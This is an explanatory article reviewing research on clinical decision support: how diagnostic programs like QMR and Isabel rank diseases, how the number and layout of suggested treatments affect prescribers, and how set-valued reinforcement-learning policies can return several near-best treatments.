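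QMR kept much of the older program's method, which used points instead of probabilities. For each disease, the developers rated how strongly a finding suggests it and how often patients with the disease have that finding. They also rated how badly each finding needs an explanation. In outline, the program then calculated:

score = points for findings the disease explains − points for expected findings the patient lacks − points for findings the disease leaves unexplained

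Suppose a patient has a fever and a new heart murmur but no cough. Two candidates are endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, and pneumonia. With invented points, the calculation might look like this:

| Finding | Endocarditis | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | +4 | +10 |
| No cough | 0 | −5 |
| New heart murmur | +20 | −10 |
| **Total** | **24** | **−5** |

If the doctor leaves out the murmur, pneumonia ranks first, by 5 points to 4. The order therefore depends on what she chooses to enter as well as on what the program contains. The points also don't show how much more likely the first disease is than the second, so a doctor who sees only the ranks can't tell a clear lead from a near tie.

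### Diagnoses gained and lost

In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (1999), Friedman, Elstein and Wolf tested QMR and a rival program, ILIAD, at three American academic medical centres. They recruited 216 people, divided equally among faculty doctors, residents (doctors in specialist training) and final-year medical students. Each participant worked through 9 of 36 difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, participants wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses, consulted one of the programs, and wrote a new list.

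The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation and 45.4% afterwards. That modest gain is the difference between two larger movements:

| | Correct diagnosis on the list afterwards | Not on the list afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list before | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Not on the list before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |

Participants added about 20% of the diagnoses they had missed and dropped about 15% of the correct ones they already had. Friedman and colleagues call the 117 dropped diagnoses "negative consultations", and there was one for every two consultations that helped.

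Whether a program helps overall therefore depends on how good its users are without it:

net change = (share missed × pick-up rate) − (share correct × drop rate)

Doctors in this study were wrong unaided in 60.5% of cases, and the program led them to the correct diagnosis in 19.8% of those. They were right unaided in the other 39.5%, and dropped the correct diagnosis in 15.3% of those after using the program. The net gain was about 6 percentage points. If both rates stayed fixed, the program would do more harm than good once doctors were right unaided in more than about 56% of cases. In practice the rates would change, since doctors presumably hold on to an obvious diagnosis more firmly than to a guess about a rare one. But the drop rate would have to fall a long way for the program to help doctors who are usually right. If a doctor is right unaided 90% of the time and the program corrects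 20% of her errors, she does worse with it if she drops more than about one in 45 of her correct diagnoses.

Students gained the most, as we would expect from this reasoning. QMR also had about twice the effect of ILIAD on the study's score for diagnostic quality (0.45 standard deviations against 0.20). The study had no group that looked at the case again without software, so some of the gains and losses may have come from reconsidering the case rather than from using the software.

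### When the correct diagnosis was in the top ten

The negative consultations could have happened because the program misled people, or because they overlooked or misunderstood good advice. To find out which, researchers needed to know what was on the screen. Berner, Maisiak and colleagues (2003) collected that information for QMR in *Clinician performance and prominence of diagnoses displayed by a clinical diagnostic decision support system*.

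Seventy internal medicine residents received two to four hours of training and then had access to QMR for two months. Each resident diagnosed four written cases, all rare or atypical. QMR could place the correct disease in its top 20 for every case if the resident used it well. The residents listed their own diagnoses, used QMR however they liked, and then revised their lists, which could hold up to 20 diseases. They also saved the last QMR screen they looked at. Eight screens went missing, which left 272 for analysis.

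Berner and colleagues grouped the ranks into fives and counted ranks 1 to 10 as prominent. Changes in the residents' diagnoses depended on whether the correct disease was in the top ten. However, the residents were also strongly anchored to the diagnoses they had made before using QMR. Those who had already thought of the correct disease were more likely to get QMR to display it prominently.

That last result complicates the others, because a resident who suspects endocarditis will probably make sure to enter the murmur, which pushes endocarditis up the list. The ranking then seems to confirm her idea independently, even though her idea helped produce it. A resident who never thought of endocarditis needs the program most but is more likely to get a list with the disease near the bottom or missing.

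The study also can't isolate the effect of rank. Residents who got the correct disease into the top ten may have been better diagnosticians, or better at using QMR, and might have improved their lists anyway. Only the last screen was saved, so they may also have noticed the disease on an earlier one.

A later experiment avoided part of this problem by fixing the list in advance. Kämmer and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, randomly assigned 90 advanced medical students to work with or without a list of 17 possible diagnoses. Students were more accurate when the list contained the correct diagnosis, which it did in only half of the cases. This is good evidence that including the correct diagnosis matters, but the experiment did not vary its rank. To measure the effect of rank cleanly, researchers would have to randomly vary the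 same correct diagnosis's position on the list.

A list probably corrects a missed diagnosis only if the right disease is on it, the doctor reads that far, and she recognises the disease as a plausible explanation. Berner (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, found signs that QMR worked this way, by reminding doctors of diseases they knew. When the right disease is missing from the top ten, the doctor sees ten wrong ones, any of which could lead her to abandon a correct initial diagnosis.

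### List length, coverage and attention

A longer list is more likely to include the right answer, which is its coverage. But doctors may pay little attention to the extra items, and those items may distract them from the rest. In the following example, with made-up numbers, the designer of a program has to choose between showing 10 diagnoses and showing 20:

| Place of the correct diagnosis | Share of cases | Doctor notices it, list of 10 | Doctor notices it, list of 20 |
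|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1–5 | 40% | 80% | 75% |
| Ranks 6–10 | 15% | 50% | 45% |
| Ranks 11–20 | 10% | Not shown | 20% |

Doubling the length of the list raises the share of cases in which it contains the correct diagnosis from 55% to 65%. But doctors notice the correct diagnosis in 38.8% of cases with the long list, compared with 39.5% with the short one, because they pay slightly less attention to the top of the longer list and miss more there than they gain at the bottom. If their attention dropped less, they would notice the correct diagnosis more often with the longer list. Newer algorithms can guarantee how often a list will contain the right answer, but not that doctors will read all of it.

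Designers can also make an item prominent without ranking it first. Isabel, a web-based program that began in children's medicine, originally showed up to 30 suggestions in sets of 10, arranged by body system, according to *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*. Later versions mark the diseases that a doctor must not miss, which could draw attention to a dangerous but unlikely disease ranked, say, 15th.

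Doctors often don't see the list at all. Junior doctors in children's wards who had access to Isabel tried to open it in only 8.6% of their assessments, and they looked at its advice in 177 of those 595 attempts. In the 104 cases that researchers examined in detail, the share of unsafe initial workups fell from 45% to 33% after the doctors used Isabel, but it led them to consider the correct diagnosis in only three patients.

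### Newer ranked-diagnosis studies

QMR and ILIAD have largely disappeared, perhaps because they took so long to use. In *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) gave 16 of Friedman's old cases to 190 Canadian students and doctors, with Isabel in place of the older programs. When participants used Isabel after reading the whole case, the share of their lists that included the correct diagnosis rose from 21% to 30%. This was about the same gain as with QMR two decades earlier, but Isabel took about three minutes per case, compared with at least 22 for the older systems. Like Friedman's study, this one had no group that revised its lists unaided. Sibbald and colleagues also point out that even experienced doctors may fail to recognise a correct suggestion if they don't know the disease or can't see how it fits the case.

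The benefit did not appear in a trial with real patients. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, tested Isabel in Swiss emergency departments that alternated between using it and working as usual. According to Swissinfo, the trial covered about 1,200 patients with non-specific complaints in four departments, and 18% of patients in each group had problems with the quality of their diagnosis. The result is not obviously due to Isabel leaving out the correct diagnosis, since the trial's protocol, *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, cites a pooled accuracy of 89% for its suggestions in earlier research. Emergency doctors may already have thought of most of the diagnoses it listed, or may not have acted on the rest.

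The timing of the list may also matter. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2015), Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues had 297 family doctors (GPs) diagnose nine simulated patients.

Some GPs saw a list of possible diagnoses before they began gathering information, and they were 6 percentage points more accurate than GPs who had no list. Others gave a diagnosis first and then saw which alternatives they could not yet rule out, which made no clear difference. Sibbald and colleagues instead found an advantage for later support. Participants who used Isabel late had the correct diagnosis on 30% of their final lists, compared with 25% for those who used it early. They suggest that revising a list of possibilities is easier than abandoning a single diagnosis.

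In trials of language models, the benefit similarly depends on the doctor's experience. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes a study in which neurology and neurosurgery residents had the correct diagnosis among their top three 19 percentage points more often with a model's help. Specialist neuroradiologists gained only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

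### From diagnosis to treatment

These results apply only partly to treatment, because a treatment list can contain several right answers. If a program ranks the four first-line drugs for cystitis and the doctor reads only the top entry, she will still prescribe an acceptable drug for most patients. Missing the fourth drug matters when the first three are unsuitable for the patient or when the doctor would prefer the fourth. Doctors are also more likely to recognise a common antibiotic than a rare disease, so unfamiliar suggestions should be less of a problem.

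However, a wrong item can do more harm on a list of treatments than on a list of diagnoses. A doctor can add a doubtful diagnosis to her list and keep the correct one there until a test settles the matter. But she usually has to commit to one treatment plan, so a new choice replaces the old one.

Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, provide some evidence of this difference. They asked 76 participants, from students to consultants, for their diagnoses, tests and treatment steps before and after using Isabel. Across 751 case episodes, the clinically important changes were:

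| | Added after using Isabel | Dropped after using Isabel |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 130 | 0 |
| Tests | 86 | 64 |
| Treatment steps | 58 | 34 |

Isabel suggested diagnoses, so the changes in treatment came from thinking about new diseases or from writing the plan a second time. A program that ranked treatments directly might produce a different balance. But the participants dropped more than one important treatment step for every two they added. They dropped no important diagnoses, so a study that counted only diagnoses would have missed this harm.

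Doctors' tendency to stick with their first idea is probably the finding that applies best to treatment choices. Berner and colleagues cite earlier work by Teich and colleagues, who found it difficult to get doctors to change plans they had already made. They also describe a case in which a doctor repeatedly ignored a program's alert about a medication overdose. If a doctor has already settled on a drug, ranking a better one high on the list may not be enough to change the doctor's mind.

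## One alternative or several: the prescribing experiments of 1995 and 2025

In a well-known survey, *Medical Decision Making in Situations That Offer Multiple Alternatives*, Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) found that doctors who had already settled on a plan were more likely to keep it when offered two alternatives instead of one. One might expect a second good alternative to make them more willing to switch, and when a different group of researchers repeated the survey with some changes thirty years later, they found that it did.

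### The hip-pain survey

Redelmeier and Shafir mailed written cases to doctors in Ontario, and 287 family doctors replied. In one case, as the behavioural science consultancy Irrational Labs retells it, a 67-year-old farmer has had pain in his right hip for a while. Nothing has helped, and his doctor has referred him for a hip replacement. The doctor then realises they forgot to try one drug, ibuprofen. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, instead read a version with two forgotten drugs, ibuprofen and piroxicam. Both are NSAIDs, the family of anti-inflammatory painkillers that also includes naproxen.

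When one drug was available, 72% of the doctors prescribed it, but only 53% prescribed either drug when there were two. Redelmeier and Shafir concluded that some doctors found it hard to decide between the drugs and so prescribed neither.

This is strange because the second group could still prescribe ibuprofen. A doctor who thinks ibuprofen is better than no drug might switch to piroxicam after learning about it, but she has no new reason to prescribe nothing. Redelmeier and Shafir found similar shifts among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons deciding which patients should have neck artery surgery first. They also found one among 41 Ontario legislators deciding whether to close a hospital. Only 32% of the legislators replied, so their result is weak evidence.

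The paper became influential, with 622 citations by Collins's (2025) count in *More options, more action*. Many readers took it to mean that decision support should limit the number of options doctors see. Redelmeier and Shafir were more careful. Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* quotes their article as calling such psychological effects "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions". Redelmeier advised doctors to choose a treatment, identify the second-best one, and check that the first is better. A ranked list with reasons would provide much of that comparison. The survey is therefore better evidence against showing two drugs with no guidance than against ranked options.

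### A replication that found no difference

For *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, Roswarski and Murray (2006) mailed a similar case to primary care and emergency doctors affiliated with Indiana University Medical Center. Roswarski's doctoral thesis, *Human decision-making in medicine*, describes it as a replication of the 1995 case. Of the 192 doctors who replied, 54.5% prescribed a drug when one was available and 56.0% when two were. With a sample of this size, the true effect of adding the second drug could plausibly range from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 16, so a fall of 19 points, as in 1995, is unlikely.

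The paper's title refers to a difference between doctors who supervised medical students and those who did not. Among the non-supervisors, 33.3% prescribed nothing when there was one drug and 63% when there were two, an even larger effect than in 1995. Among supervisors, the share fell from 49.3% to 37%, although that change could easily be chance. Judging from the percentages, only about 50 of the doctors did not supervise students. Roswarski and Murray also looked at experience, workload, fatigue and continuing education, and with that many factors, one will often look important by chance. Still, supervision is one possible reason why the 1995 result did not replicate, because the Indiana doctors worked with a teaching hospital and most of them supervised students.

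### The 2025 trial

*Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (Altinger, Maher and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, run online. It analysed answers from 402 primary care physicians in 46 US states, who each decided two written cases. For both cases, 200 physicians saw one alternative to the current plan and 202 saw more than one.

The first case was an updated version of the hip patient's. The current plan was to refer him to a surgeon, and the alternatives were to refer him and also start a new NSAID. The experiment compared offering one NSAID option with offering two.

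The second case looked more like real decision support. Two weeks earlier, a patient with chronic back pain had received a three-day supply of oxycodone, an opioid, for a flare-up, and the patient now wanted another supply. When the physician began the order, an alert suggested an NSAID instead. It listed one NSAID for some physicians and two, three or four for others.

| Case | Left the current plan, one alternative | Left the current plan, two or more |
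|---|---|---|
| Hip pain | 115 of 200 (57.5%) | 137 of 202 (67.8%) |
| Back pain and opioids | 61 of 200 (30.5%) | 114 of 202 (56.4%) |
| Both | 176 of 400 (44.0%) | 251 of 404 (62.1%) |

The odds of leaving the plan were 176 to 224 with one alternative and 251 to 153 with several, so they were 2.09 times as high with several. Altinger and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.90, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 3.30, after accounting for each physician making two decisions and for the effect differing between the cases. The trial is therefore good evidence that more alternatives increased switching, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

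The 2025 paper misreports the 1995 result. It says that 47% of the 1995 doctors chose an alternative when they had one and 28% when they had two. In fact, 28% prescribed nothing when they had one drug to consider, and 47% prescribed nothing when they had two. The mistake doesn't affect the 2025 data or the direction of the disagreement between the two papers.

Despite randomisation, women made up 58% of the physicians in the 2025 trial who saw one alternative and 41% of those who saw several. The main analysis did not adjust for this. However, the imbalance can't explain the opioid result. Even if every man had left the plan and every woman had kept it, the difference between the groups would have been about 16 points, and the actual difference was 26. The 10-point difference in the hip case is less certain.

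It is also unclear how typical these physicians were. They belonged to a paid online research panel, half spent no more than half of their working hours in clinical practice, and 71% taught medical students for at least six hours a week. If Roswarski and Murray were right that supervising students protects doctors from this bias, most of the doctors in the 2025 trial were protected.

### How much switching should extra options cause?

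If a screen shows more alternatives, more doctors will probably pick one of them, just as more people buy a drink from a shop that stocks more kinds. A rule proposed by the psychologist Duncan Luce gives a rough idea of how large this effect should be. Each option has a weight that reflects how attractive it is, and the chance of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options. If the current plan has a weight of 1 and each of *n* alternatives has a weight of *w*, then:

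share leaving the plan = nw / (1 + nw)

In the opioid case, 30.5% of physicians left the plan when they saw one alternative, so *w* = 0.305 / 0.695, or about 0.44. If the other NSAIDs were equally attractive, the rule predicts the following:

| NSAIDs in the alert | Predicted to leave the plan | Actually left the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5% (used to set *w*) | 30.5% (61 of 200) |
| 2 | 47% | 55.2% (37 of 67) |
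| 3 | 57% | 58.8% (40 of 68) |
| 4 | 64% | 55.2% (37 of 67) |

These results show no sign of the kind of overload described in the 1995 survey. If extra options had made physicians more likely to keep their existing plan, fewer than 30.5% would have left it, but well over half did, even with four alternatives.

The trial can't show whether the benefit stops at two alternatives or keeps growing slowly. Two alternatives had a larger effect than predicted, and the third and fourth added nothing clear, which suggests a ceiling. A press release on RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making?* (2025) calls this a "sweet spot" in the number of options. But each of these groups had fewer than 70 physicians, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. If six more physicians in the last group had left the plan, the result would have matched the prediction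 of 64%. Across the three groups, the rule predicts that 55.8% would leave the plan, and 56.4% did.

The same calculation shows how unusual the 1995 result was:

| Hip case | Prescribed with one drug | Predicted with two | Actually prescribed with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir | 72% | 84% | 53% |
| Roswarski and Murray | 54.5% | 71% | 56.0% |
| Altinger and colleagues | 57.5% | 73% | 67.8% |

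A well-known weakness of the rule is that it treats near-duplicates as separate options. A physician might first decide between an opioid and an NSAID, and only then think about which NSAID. In that case, about 30% would leave the plan however many NSAIDs were on the screen. The Indiana doctors behaved roughly like this, but the physicians in the opioid case did not, so something about the longer list must have changed how they saw the choice between an opioid and an NSAID.

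Altinger and colleagues raise the possibility that the list conveyed an implicit recommendation. Prescribers who see an alert with several NSAIDs and one opioid may infer that its designer thinks the patient should have an NSAID. This would fit a ceiling effect, because two NSAIDs may convey that recommendation as well as four.

Another possible explanation is that physicians have favourite drugs. Altinger and colleagues tried to rule this out by choosing NSAIDs with similar risks and benefits and drawing each physician's options at random from a longer list. But a physician who trusts one particular NSAID is still twice as likely to see it when shown two randomly chosen drugs as when shown one. If this explains the effect, then doctors were picking the treatment they knew best, which is one of the main benefits that advocates of showing several options hope for, rather than a bias.

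### Leaving the plan and choosing well

The trial measured how often physicians changed the plan, so it does not show that those who saw several alternatives made better decisions. Altinger and colleagues wrote the cases so that keeping the plan and changing it would both be reasonable, and they told the physicians there was no single right answer. The press release nevertheless describes the 62% as having chosen "a better option". That is defensible for the back-pain patient, since NSAIDs are generally safer than opioids, but harder to defend for the hip patient, who had already tried one NSAID without much benefit.

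None of the alternatives was wrong for the patient, so the trial could not detect commission errors, in which doctors follow bad advice. If a longer list persuades doctors to change their plan because it looks like a stronger recommendation, it could also persuade them when their plan was right and the software was wrong. A hospital trying to reduce opioid prescribing might welcome the extra persuasion, but one worried about automation bias would want to know how many doctors keep a good plan when shown bad alternatives.

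The screens also didn't rank the NSAIDs or give reasons for preferring one to another. The single alternative was close to a single-answer output. Ranking the longer lists might have helped physicians who were stuck between similar drugs, much as QMR's users were more likely to take up a disease near the top of its list. Or it might have drawn everyone to the first drug and made the others irrelevant.

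Finally, the alternatives were all the same kind of treatment. Altinger and colleagues left out exercise, for example, to isolate the effect of the number of options. Real lists often contain options that are much less alike, such as a pill, an operation and waiting. Redelmeier and Shafir expected the bias to appear when the alternatives conflict and the doctor is uncertain, so four similar painkillers are a weak test of that prediction. A sepsis trial that compared the formats directly suggests the opposite of the 2025 result, which is another reason not to generalise from painkillers.

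### Grouping and default settings

Designers can change what doctors choose without adding or removing options. Tannenbaum, Doctor and colleagues (2015), in *Nudging Physician Prescription Decisions by Partitioning the Order Set*, tested this with 84 primary care providers in the Chicago area. Each provider read seven cases of respiratory infection and chose treatments from an order set, a menu of treatments and tests that a doctor can order together.

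The two menus for each case contained the same treatments but grouped them differently. When the patient didn't need antibiotics, one menu listed over-the-counter medicines individually and grouped the prescription drugs, and the other did the reverse. When the patient did need antibiotics, the researchers did the same with narrow-spectrum drugs, which target fewer kinds of bacteria, and broad-spectrum ones. Providers chose the more aggressive treatments 11.5 percentage points less often when the menu grouped them than when it listed them individually. The confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 20.1 points, so the effect is probably real but could be small.

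So even an unranked list is not neutral. In the cystitis example, a designer could give each of the four first-line drugs its own line and group all the fluoroquinolones under a single entry, or do the reverse. The doctor could order the same drugs from either screen, but she would probably order fluoroquinolones more often from the second.

Menu layout also complicates the opioid result of 2025. The alert with four NSAIDs gave them four lines and the opioid one, much like the menus that led Tannenbaum's providers to choose aggressive treatment less often. Altinger and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation. To separate the effect of offering several drugs from the effect of listing them on separate lines, researchers could compare an alert that lists four NSAIDs on four lines with one that offers "an NSAID" on a single line and shows the same four drugs when the physician clicks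 on it.

Tiered lists could have the same problem. Suppose a screen shows one preferred treatment and six acceptable ones, each on its own line. The label directs the doctor to the preferred treatment, but the layout gives the acceptable ones six times as much space. None of these studies tested whether the label or the layout has more influence on the doctor's choice. A designer who wants doctors to follow the label could collapse the acceptable tier, but this would hide some of the alternatives the list was meant to show.

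Default settings, which take effect unless the doctor changes them, can have an even stronger influence. The Center for Advanced Hindsight, a behavioural research group, describes an experiment in which medical residents used one of two versions of an order set. One version started with no orders selected, while the other started with some or all selected, and residents had to remove the ones they did not want. Residents with preselected orders ordered more unnecessary items, and those who started from a blank menu left out more items the patient needed. These errors closely resemble commission and omission errors, and the experiment suggests that designers may have to accept more of one to reduce the other.

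Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises a review of 39 studies of such nudges, meaning changes to how a screen or form presents a choice. Of the nudges studied, 73% significantly improved clinicians' decisions, and the most effective tended to change the default or reduce the number of options. This is weaker evidence for showing fewer treatments than it seems, because researchers in studies like these usually decide in advance which choice counts as an improvement. A strong nudge towards that choice is ideal if it is right for every patient, but the right choice may depend on something the software doesn't know, which makes the nudge risky.

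### Alternatives and reasons in real prescribing

Trials in real practices are a more demanding test than surveys of whether suggested alternatives work. Doctors answering a survey can change their minds without consequence, but a patient in a clinic may be expecting a particular drug.

The best-known experiment is by Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, which covered 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers tested ways to reduce antibiotic prescribing for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help. In some practices, the record system suggested other treatments. In others, doctors who prescribed an antibiotic had to type a justification, which colleagues could read in the patient's record. If they left it blank, the record said that no justification was given.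 Some practices had both, and some received emails comparing their doctors with the best performers.

| | Antibiotic rate at the start | After 18 months | Extra reduction compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (95% CI −0.1 to 7.8) |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points (95% CI 2.9 to 9.1) |

The justification clearly reduced prescribing, and so did the emails, by 5.2 points more than in the control practices (95% CI 1.6 to 6.9). The effect of suggested alternatives could have been chance. The trial therefore gives stronger evidence that justifications work than that alternatives do, but it doesn't show that justifications work better, because the two estimates are close and their intervals overlap a lot.

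A tiered list gives the doctor a reason for each option, whereas a required justification makes the doctor give the software a reason. It also makes one choice more troublesome than the others. This is useful when the software is right, as it nearly always is about antibiotics for a cold, but when it is wrong, the extra typing and the prospect of colleagues reading the justification would discourage doctors who had spotted the mistake from overriding the software.

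A smaller trial of the same ideas, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, shows why comparison groups matter. Antibiotic prescribing for infections that did not need antibiotics fell from 24.7% of visits to 5.2% in a year. But the researchers could not link the fall to suggested alternatives, justifications or comparisons with peers. All the clinicians had first completed an educational module and knew they were in a study, which may have been enough to reduce prescribing. Suggested alternatives were associated with less prescribing only for a more loosely defined group of respiratory diagnoses and symptoms.

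*Behavioural nudges to reduce low-value care for low back pain* (Altinger, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, is the closest real-world counterpart to the opioid case. They tested alerts in eight emergency departments in Sydney. When a doctor ordered a scan or an opioid for back pain, the alert listed the situations that justify a spinal scan or suggested alternatives to opioids. Some departments also had posters in the waiting room to change patients' expectations. The researchers counted how often patients had an unnecessary scan, went home with an opioid prescription, or both.

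The trial did not show that the alerts helped. The undesired outcome occurred in 39.4% of visits in departments with the alerts and 35.0% in departments without them. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.31 (confidence interval 0.84 to 2.05), which is compatible with anything from a modest benefit to a doubling of the odds. With only eight departments, the trial could not give a more precise estimate.

The Sydney trial compared alerts with no alerts, not one alternative with several, so its result doesn't directly contradict the 2025 experiment. But it suggests that the online experiment overstates what an alert can do in a busy department. Physicians in the experiment had to read the alternatives to answer the question, whereas a doctor in an emergency department can dismiss an alert without reading it.

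Some prompts have worked much better. CIDRAP's *Computerized stewardship alert tied to improved antibiotic prescribing for skin, abdominal infections* describes two trials, both called INSPIRE, that randomised 92 American hospitals. When a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic, an algorithm estimated the patient's risk of having bacteria resistant to several drugs. If the risk was 10% or less, a prompt recommended a standard-spectrum antibiotic instead. The prompt therefore recommended one class of drug, backed by a reason specific to the patient.

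| Infection | Patients | Given an extended-spectrum drug, prompt hospitals | Given an extended-spectrum drug, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 118,562 | 55.4% before, 43.0% after | 57.0% before, 56.0% after |
| Abdominal | 198,480 | 47.8% before, 37.6% after | 48.2% before, 50.5% after |

Patients in the hospitals that used prompts did not stay longer. For abdominal infections, the researchers could not tell whether the change affected how soon patients moved to intensive care.

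The prompt seems to have changed few orders. Doctors who saw it switched to a standard-spectrum drug only 9.5% of the time for skin infections and 12.2% for abdominal ones. In an editorial that CIDRAP quotes, Hasegawa and Livorsi conclude that the prompts directly caused only a small part of the improvement. The hospitals also gave doctors training and feedback on their prescribing, and either could have caused much of the improvement.

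However, we would also expect a low switch rate if the prompt had taught doctors something. After seeing it twice, a doctor may learn that most of her patients are at low risk and start with a standard-spectrum drug, so she never triggers the prompt again. The doctors who still trigger it will increasingly be those who have a reason to disagree with it.

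## Algorithms that return every near-best treatment

In the prescribing experiments, researchers chose which alternatives doctors saw. An algorithm can instead learn from patient records how well each treatment tends to work and score every option. It could then easily show doctors all the options that score well, but most such algorithms output only the treatment with the highest score.

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2018. It suggests doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive-care patients with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give these patients fluids and add vasopressors if their blood pressure stays too low. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients who reach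 this stage, called septic shock, die in hospital, and doctors still debate the right balance between the two treatments.

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, a method for finding the actions that lead to the best results over a series of decisions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how it learned from the records of 17,083 patients. The researchers split the records into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 states, each covering patients with similar measurements. There were 25 possible actions, combining five doses of fluid with five of vasopressor. For each action in each state, the algorithm estimated a value:

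value of an action = immediate reward + discount × average value of the next state

*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar set-up. The reward was +100 if the patient survived, −100 if they died in hospital, and zero at every earlier step. The discount was 0.99, which makes late rewards count almost as much as early ones. A high value therefore means a good chance of survival, assuming the best choices later on.

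The AI Clinician recommends the treatment with the highest value, so its output looks the same whether the second-best is almost as good or far worse. Milani Fard and Pineau (2011), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, give two reasons why this is a problem. The best few treatments may be almost equal, or there may be too little data to tell which is best. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) argue in *Set-Valued Policy Learning* that naming one treatment is somewhat arbitrary in either case.

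A doctor's knowledge of the patient is also most useful when treatments are nearly tied. Two doses of a drug might lead to the same survival rate while one causes much worse side effects, and a value based only on survival doesn't reflect that difference.

### Keeping every treatment within a tolerance

Milani Fard and Pineau proposed that the algorithm return a set of actions for each state and leave the choice to the user. Tang and colleagues call this a set-valued policy. For a single decision, the rule is simple:

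keep a treatment if its value ≥ (1 − tolerance) × the best treatment's value

Suppose four treatments have estimated values of 0.90, 0.89, 0.86 and 0.70, and the tolerance is 5%. The cut-off is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the first three treatments stay on the list.

| Treatment | Estimated value | On the list? | Range if each estimate could be off by 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Yes | 0.87–0.93 |
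| B | 0.89 | Yes | 0.86–0.92 |
| C | 0.86 | Yes | 0.83–0.89 |
| D | 0.70 | No | 0.67–0.73 |

If 0.03 is the standard error of each estimate and the errors are independent, the chance that A is really better than B is only about 59%. The software should show them as tied, because numbering them 1 and 2 would give doctors a reason to prefer A that the data don't support.

Treatment C is harder to classify. It has about a 17% chance of being better than A, but it could also be well outside the tolerance. For example, its true value might be 0.83 and A's 0.93. The tolerance limits how much the doctor gives up according to the estimates, which may be wrong. Treatment D is clearly worse.

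Designers also have to choose whether to define "near-best" by a percentage of the best treatment's value or by a fixed margin below it. A fixed margin of 0.05 is small when the best treatment has a value of 0.90. But if a very sick patient's best treatment has a value of 0.10, the same margin allows a treatment worth half as much. Tang and colleagues use a percentage for this reason.

### Allowing for later decisions

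Sepsis patients need a new dose decision every few hours, which makes the rule harder to apply. The usual estimates assume that the doctor will make the best choice at every later step, but a doctor who sees a list each time may choose a different option.

Suppose treatment C leads to a second decision between options worth 0.86 and 0.82. Both go on the second list because both are within 5% of the best option at that point. A doctor who picks C and then the weaker option ends up with 0.82, almost 9% below the 0.90 that was available at the start. Over three days of four-hourly decisions, there are 18 chances to lose up to 5%. In the worst case, a doctor who always chose from the approved lists would leave the patient with about 40% of the original value (0.95 to the power of 18).

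Milani Fard and Pineau therefore measure a list by its worst case. When patients can't return to an earlier state, a program can build the lists backwards:

1. Calculate the best achievable value in every state.
2. At the last decision, keep every treatment within the tolerance.
3. Give that state the value of the worst treatment on its list.
4. Move back one decision and recalculate each treatment's value, assuming that the doctor will later pick the worst listed option.
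5. Keep the treatments that are still within the tolerance of the best achievable value, and repeat back to the start.

In the example, step 4 lowers C's value from 0.86 to 0.82, so C comes off the first list. The best treatment always stays on the list. Tang and colleagues' algorithm learns such lists directly from patient records, without first building a model of how patients move between states. They proved that it finds a unique solution when rewards aren't negative and patients can't return to an earlier state. Intensive-care patients can improve and then relapse into the same state, so the proof doesn't cover the sepsis data. In simulations with loops, the method still usually worked as long as the tolerance was small and the algorithm didn't look too far ahead.

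More than one collection of lists may also be valid, because adding an option to one decision can use up the tolerance needed to add one to another. Milani Fard and Pineau's program maximises the total number of options, but a hospital might prefer to have them in the decisions where patients' preferences matter most.

They tried the method on a trial of more than 4,000 patients with depression, aiming for the best chance of remission. These were the results for the second round of treatment:

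| Depression score | Best treatment | Added at 1% tolerance | Added at 1.5% | Added at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 9 | Cognitive therapy | None | Sertraline | Bupropion; citalopram plus buspirone |
| 9–11 | Citalopram plus bupropion | None | Citalopram plus cognitive therapy | None |
| 12–15 | Venlafaxine | None | Citalopram plus buspirone | Cognitive therapy |
| 16–27 | Cognitive therapy | Citalopram plus cognitive therapy | None | None |

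For a patient with mild depression, a single-answer program would suggest only talking therapy. A patient who would much rather take a pill or can't get an appointment with a therapist would want to know that sertraline is within 1.5% of talking therapy. Milani Fard and Pineau suggest that doctors could see the whole table and use a small tolerance when they want to rely on the software and a larger one when they trust their own assessment more.

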